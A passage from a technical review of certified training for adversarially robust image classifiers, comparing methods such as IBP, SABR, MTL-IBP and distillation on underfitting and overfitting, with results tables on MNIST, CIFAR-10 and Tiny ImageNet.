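Mao and colleagues tested whether weaker regularization produces better certified networks by plotting each network's certified accuracy against its propagation tightness, their measure of regularization strength.

At the smaller radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. This relationship did not hold at the larger radius, where networks with similar tightness could differ markedly in certified accuracy and the least regularized network wasn't always the best.

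Comparing methods this way can't isolate the effect of regularization, because the methods also differ in their attacks and losses. Mao and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, which varied the box ratio in SABR and STAPS and the weight in MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As they put less emphasis on the interval bounds, certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images both rose at first. Beyond some point, certified accuracy fell sharply while accuracy on unaltered images kept rising.

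We would expect the first part of that curve from a network that underfits, since relaxing the constraint improves everything. In the second part, the missing proofs start to outweigh the better fit. At 8/255 the first part seems to be very short or absent, at least for certified accuracy.

The share of active neurons may help explain these results. On MNIST at radius 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP did. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training also kept more active than IBP, but none of the other certified methods did. Inactive ReLUs have tight bounds but contribute nothing to the classification, and a neuron that stays inactive is hard to reactivate. But the number of active neurons is an imperfect measure of effective capacity. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and still performed better.

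### How much of the underfitting was poor tuning?

Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for better settings, giving every method the same budget of three 100-trial searches for each dataset and radius. Each trial tested the combination of settings that a statistical model of the earlier trials predicted would most improve on the trade-offs found so far.

They searched for a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images. Complete verification would have been too slow for every trial, so they used faster verifiers during the search and ran complete verification only on a selection of the best networks.

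The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with Mao and colleagues' benchmark. Each pair gives accuracy on unaltered test images, then certified accuracy. The last column repeats the earlier estimate of minimum training error, which assumes the generalization gap on unaltered images is no larger than the PGD network's.

| Radius | Method | Benchmark | After the search | Implied minimum training error |
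|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% | 21.2% → 19.5% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% | 21.1% → 12.3% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% | 10.8% → 8.5% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 9.9% → 8.8% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 30.2% → 27.7% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.3% / 32.6% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.5% → 26.2% |
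| 8/255 | SABR | 52.7% / 35.3% | 56.1% / 34.3% | 26.0% → 22.7% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 24.4% → 24.5% |

By this estimate, poor tuning accounted for up to two-fifths of CROWN-IBP's underfitting at 2/255, but less than a tenth of IBP's at 8/255. Tuning doesn't explain all of CROWN-IBP's improvement, because Kaulen and colleagues also bounded each class separately, whereas the benchmark bounded the loss as a whole to save computation.

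The largest changes came on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, where SABR's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 30.6% to 42.1% and its certified accuracy rose from 21.0% to 27.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, every method's certified accuracy is still near 35%.

Even the improved figures are somewhat optimistic. Like most researchers in the field, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test set. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set, the resulting networks were almost always worse at both radii, which they attribute to inflated test results. The validation set took up a fifth of the training images, so having less data could explain part of the difference if they didn't retrain on the full set afterwards. Each trial also used a single random seed, which favours lucky runs, and they treat differences of less than half a point as insignificant.

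The settings that mattered most suggest what had gone wrong. The original form of IBP training mixes in the ordinary loss with a weight κ:

loss = κ · loss on the unaltered image + (1 − κ) · IBP loss.

Later work dropped the first term, but the search often brought it back, together with a longer warm-up on unaltered images and a slower increase in the radius. All three changes make early training easier. However, SABR did better on Tiny ImageNet when the radius increased faster than in earlier work.

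For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training at a radius larger than the test radius tended to raise certified accuracy. Underfitting alone doesn't easily explain this, because a larger radius makes the training set harder to fit. The result suggests that even strongly regularized networks can lack margin on new images.

### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarial training fits the data much better than certified training does with the same architecture. De Palma tried to transfer part of that fit through knowledge distillation from an adversarially trained seven-layer network to a certifiably trained student with the same architecture.

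The student's basic loss, CC-IBP, closely resembles MTL-IBP but mixes margins instead of losses. In the two-input example it gives (1 − α)ε + α(−ε) = ε − 2αε, which happens to match SABR's result. A second loss term pulls the student's features, the inputs to its last layer, towards the teacher's.

Let tⱼ be the teacher's feature j on the unaltered image. For the student, the method takes the feature's value on an attacked image and its IBP interval, and mixes them with the same weight α to get a narrower interval [lⱼ, uⱼ]. The extra loss is

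D = sum over j of max{ (lⱼ − tⱼ)², (uⱼ − tⱼ)² }.

The largest squared distance from a point to an interval occurs at one of the interval's ends, so checking both ends is enough. The total loss is CC-IBP + (5/w) · D, where w is the number of features. D is an upper bound on how far the student's features can be from the teacher's within the ball when α = 1, and measures the distance only at the attacked image when α = 0.

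These are averages over six runs:

| Data and radius | Unaltered images, without → with teacher | Certified, without → with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% → 81.6% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% → 55.2% | 34.9% → 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% → 43.9% | 26.5% → 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.4% → 28.6% | 13.6% → 14.1% |

Distillation improved both measures at the small radii. At 8/255, only the gain on unaltered images was statistically significant. In similar experiments with SABR and MTL-IBP, neither measure improved significantly at 8/255.

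The gap between teacher and student may explain the difference. At 2/255, the student classified 81.6% of unaltered images correctly and the teacher 88.2%. At 8/255, the student managed only 55.1% and the teacher 78.2%, so the student may be unable to reproduce many of the teacher's features while half the weight in its loss is still on interval bounds. The teacher also needs to be robust, since teachers trained only on unaltered images gave worse results.

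Dong and colleagues used distillation to reduce overfitting in adversarial training, so its success in certified training doesn't show that it reduces underfitting. The teacher could help the student fit the training data better, or it could act as a regularizer that improves generalization. Comparing training accuracy with and without the teacher would distinguish the two.

Tuning can achieve nearly as much as distillation on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues found a SABR network with 82.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 64.1% certified accuracy, compared with 81.6% and 64.4% for De Palma's distilled network. Their result is the best of many trials, while De Palma's is an average, so the comparison slightly favours tuning. Combining tuning with distillation is an obvious next step.

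SortNet, the 1-Lipschitz architecture, had the best certified accuracy at 8/255 in De Palma's comparison, with 40.4% against 35.5% for the first of the six distilled runs. Their accuracies on unaltered images were almost the same, at 54.8% and 55.1%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet's result shows that at least 40% is possible on this data, but the two networks are also certified differently, so the ReLUs may not be the cause of the gap.

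### A different radius for each image

Standard certified training uses the same radius around every image, which may be too large for some of them. If an image lies close to another class, the network can satisfy the loss only by shrinking the intervals around it, which usually means restricting weights that are needed to classify other images.

A radius adapted to each example would relax the demand where it does the most harm. The training problem becomes

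minimize the sum over i of L(xᵢ, εᵢ), with each εᵢ between 0 and ε,

where L(xᵢ, εᵢ) is the certified loss for image i at its own radius. A simple rule would raise εᵢ after the network certifies the image and lower it after a failure. At εᵢ = 0, the image contributes only its ordinary loss. SABR does something different, because it moves its box for each image but gives every box the same size.

Mao and colleagues didn't test this, but their comparison of mistakes gives a reason to try it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with six certified methods and counted how many of the six could certify each of the 10,000 test images:

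| Radius | Certified by none: observed | Expected if mistakes were independent | Certified by all six: observed | Expected if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

At 8/255, more than half of the images were not certified by any method. The pattern also holds across architectures. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a five-layer IBP network failed to certify 771 images and a seven-layer one failed to certify 620. They had 526 failures in common, compared with about 48 expected if the failures were independent. Difficulty therefore seems to depend largely on the image, as Dong and colleagues found in adversarial training. Mao and colleagues suggest curriculum learning, in which a network learns easier images first. Adapting the radius to each image is a related idea, except that training may never use the full radius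 on the hard images.

This would probably raise accuracy on unaltered images, but its effect on certified accuracy is uncertain. An image certified only at ε/2 still counts as a failure at ε, so any gain would have to come from other images. Some images may also need a training radius above ε, since a larger training radius helped IBP at 8/255. A fair test would compare adaptive radii with a fixed radius that has the same average, because otherwise any benefit might come from making the task easier.

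For an adversarially trained network that overfits, raising the radius on easy images might be more promising than lowering it on hard ones. Yu and colleagues traced much of the late decline in such networks to training images on which the attack had become too weak.

### Adding a certified loss to adversarial training

If bound-based losses regularize strongly, adding a small amount of one might help adversarial training. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* by tuning certified losses for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. They mainly wanted to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that affects training with single-step attacks.

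On an 18-layer network, MTL-IBP was difficult to use. The IBP loss at the start of training was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower networks common in certified training, so the weighted sum tended either to ignore the bounds or to be swamped by them. A variant called Exp-IBP multiplies the losses instead:

loss = (PGD loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α.

More generally, the first factor can use any attack. Taking the logarithm shows why this helps:

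log loss = (1 − α) · log(attack loss) + α · log(IBP loss).

With Exp-IBP, halving the IBP loss lowers the logarithm of the total loss by the same amount whether the IBP loss starts at 10 or at 10¹⁰. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, using IBP bounds alone, De Palma and colleagues reached nearly 20% certified accuracy with Exp-IBP and practically none with MTL-IBP. Both methods used the same architecture and the same two component losses, so the difference came from how they combined the losses. Some underfitting in certified training is therefore probably a failure of optimization.

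They also designed ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less computation. It ignores the activation functions and multiplies the input radius by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn, which adds the computation of one extra pass through the network. All three methods prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, but MTL-IBP caused it in one experiment on images of house numbers.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network trained for 160 epochs. N-FGSM is a single-step attack with added noise, and ForwAbs was used on top of it.

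| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| IBP alone | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |

IBP scored almost 11 points below ten-step PGD at 8/255, but 1.6 points above it at 24/255. The confidence intervals overlap at 16/255, so the small lead there could be noise. Every method does badly at 24/255, and PGD remains ahead on CIFAR-100. De Palma and colleagues attribute the poor results on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes.

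A certified loss can thus make training work when the attack is too weak or the radius is very large, but it greatly reduces robustness when PGD already works well. These experiments don't show whether it also reduces robust overfitting. It probably would, since any sufficiently strong regularizer limits memorization, but it could also damage the network, as strong weight penalties did in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

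### Remedies for overfitting in a network that underfits

Weight penalties give the clearest direct evidence that a remedy for overfitting can backfire. Mao and colleagues searched for the best penalty on the absolute size of the weights for each method. The table gives the strengths they chose, in millionths:

| Training method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
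|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| SABR | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| IBP | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

PGD needed at least as strong a penalty as the certified methods in every setting. MTL-IBP needed as strong a penalty as PGD on MNIST at 0.1 and on Tiny ImageNet. In both cases, MTL-IBP worked best with a small weight on the interval bounds, so relaxing the bounds apparently increased the need for regularization. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, no certified method benefited from a penalty, and even the weakest penalty lowered IBP's result by 0.9 points.

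The evidence on other remedies is thinner. Mao and colleagues used random crops and flips for every CIFAR-10 network, so their benchmark can't show whether IBP would do better without augmentation. De Palma didn't use early stopping. Early stopping would be awkward in certified training because the radius takes 80 epochs or more to reach its full value on CIFAR-10, and a network saved earlier has trained on an easier problem.

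Widening the network didn't help IBP at 8/255 in the earlier experiments. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the comparison at 2/255, tuning each architecture separately. The wide network gave very strong trade-offs, but for SABR more than half of the Pareto front came from the standard-width network. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may have put the larger networks at a disadvantage.

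The final table shows how each remedy affects underfitting and overfitting. Entries marked "tested" come from experiments that measured the remedy on a network that probably had the condition, and those marked "inferred" rest on reasoning or indirect evidence. The main example of underfitting is IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The main example of overfitting is adversarial training on the original CIFAR-10 images, and Lipschitz networks are a second example.

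| Remedy | Network that underfits | Network that overfits | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Inferred: no benefit, and harmful if training stops before the full radius | Tested: recovers 8.2 points in adversarial training, at most 0.5 in Lipschitz networks | Rice and colleagues; Altstidl and colleagues |
| Dropout | Inferred: harmful, because it reduces effective capacity | Tested: adds 2.3 points to SortNet trained on real images | Altstidl and colleagues |
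| Weight decay and similar penalties | Tested: costs IBP 0.9 points at 8/255 | Tested: weak penalties don't stop the late decline, and strong ones damage the network | Mao and colleagues; Rice and colleagues |
| Augmentation | Inferred: harmful, because it makes the training set harder to fit | Tested: Cutout and mixup help less than early stopping | Prach and Lampert; Rice and colleagues |
| More data | Tested in initial experiments: generated images made a bound-based method much worse, perhaps because of poor settings | Tested: large gains in adversarial training, usually 2 to 5 points in Lipschitz networks | Altstidl and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
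| Greater width | Tested: no gain for IBP at 8/255 from doubling the usual width | Tested: helps adversarial training; in Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 alone, helps at small radii and hurts at large ones | Mao, Müller and colleagues; Rice and colleagues; Hu, Hu and Fredrikson |
| Longer training | Tested only together with other settings: longer warm-up and a slower rise in radius often help | Tested: harmful in adversarial training on a small dataset, nearly harmless in Lipschitz networks | Kaulen and colleagues; Rice and colleagues; Altstidl and colleagues |
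| Relaxed bounds (SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP) | Tested: up to 8.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, almost none at 8/255 | Inferred: harmful, because the loss moves closer to adversarial training | Mao and colleagues |
| Distillation from a robust teacher | Tested: 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, no clear gain at 8/255 | Tested: with weight averaging, cuts the late decline from 5.9 points to 0.6 | De Palma; Dong and colleagues |
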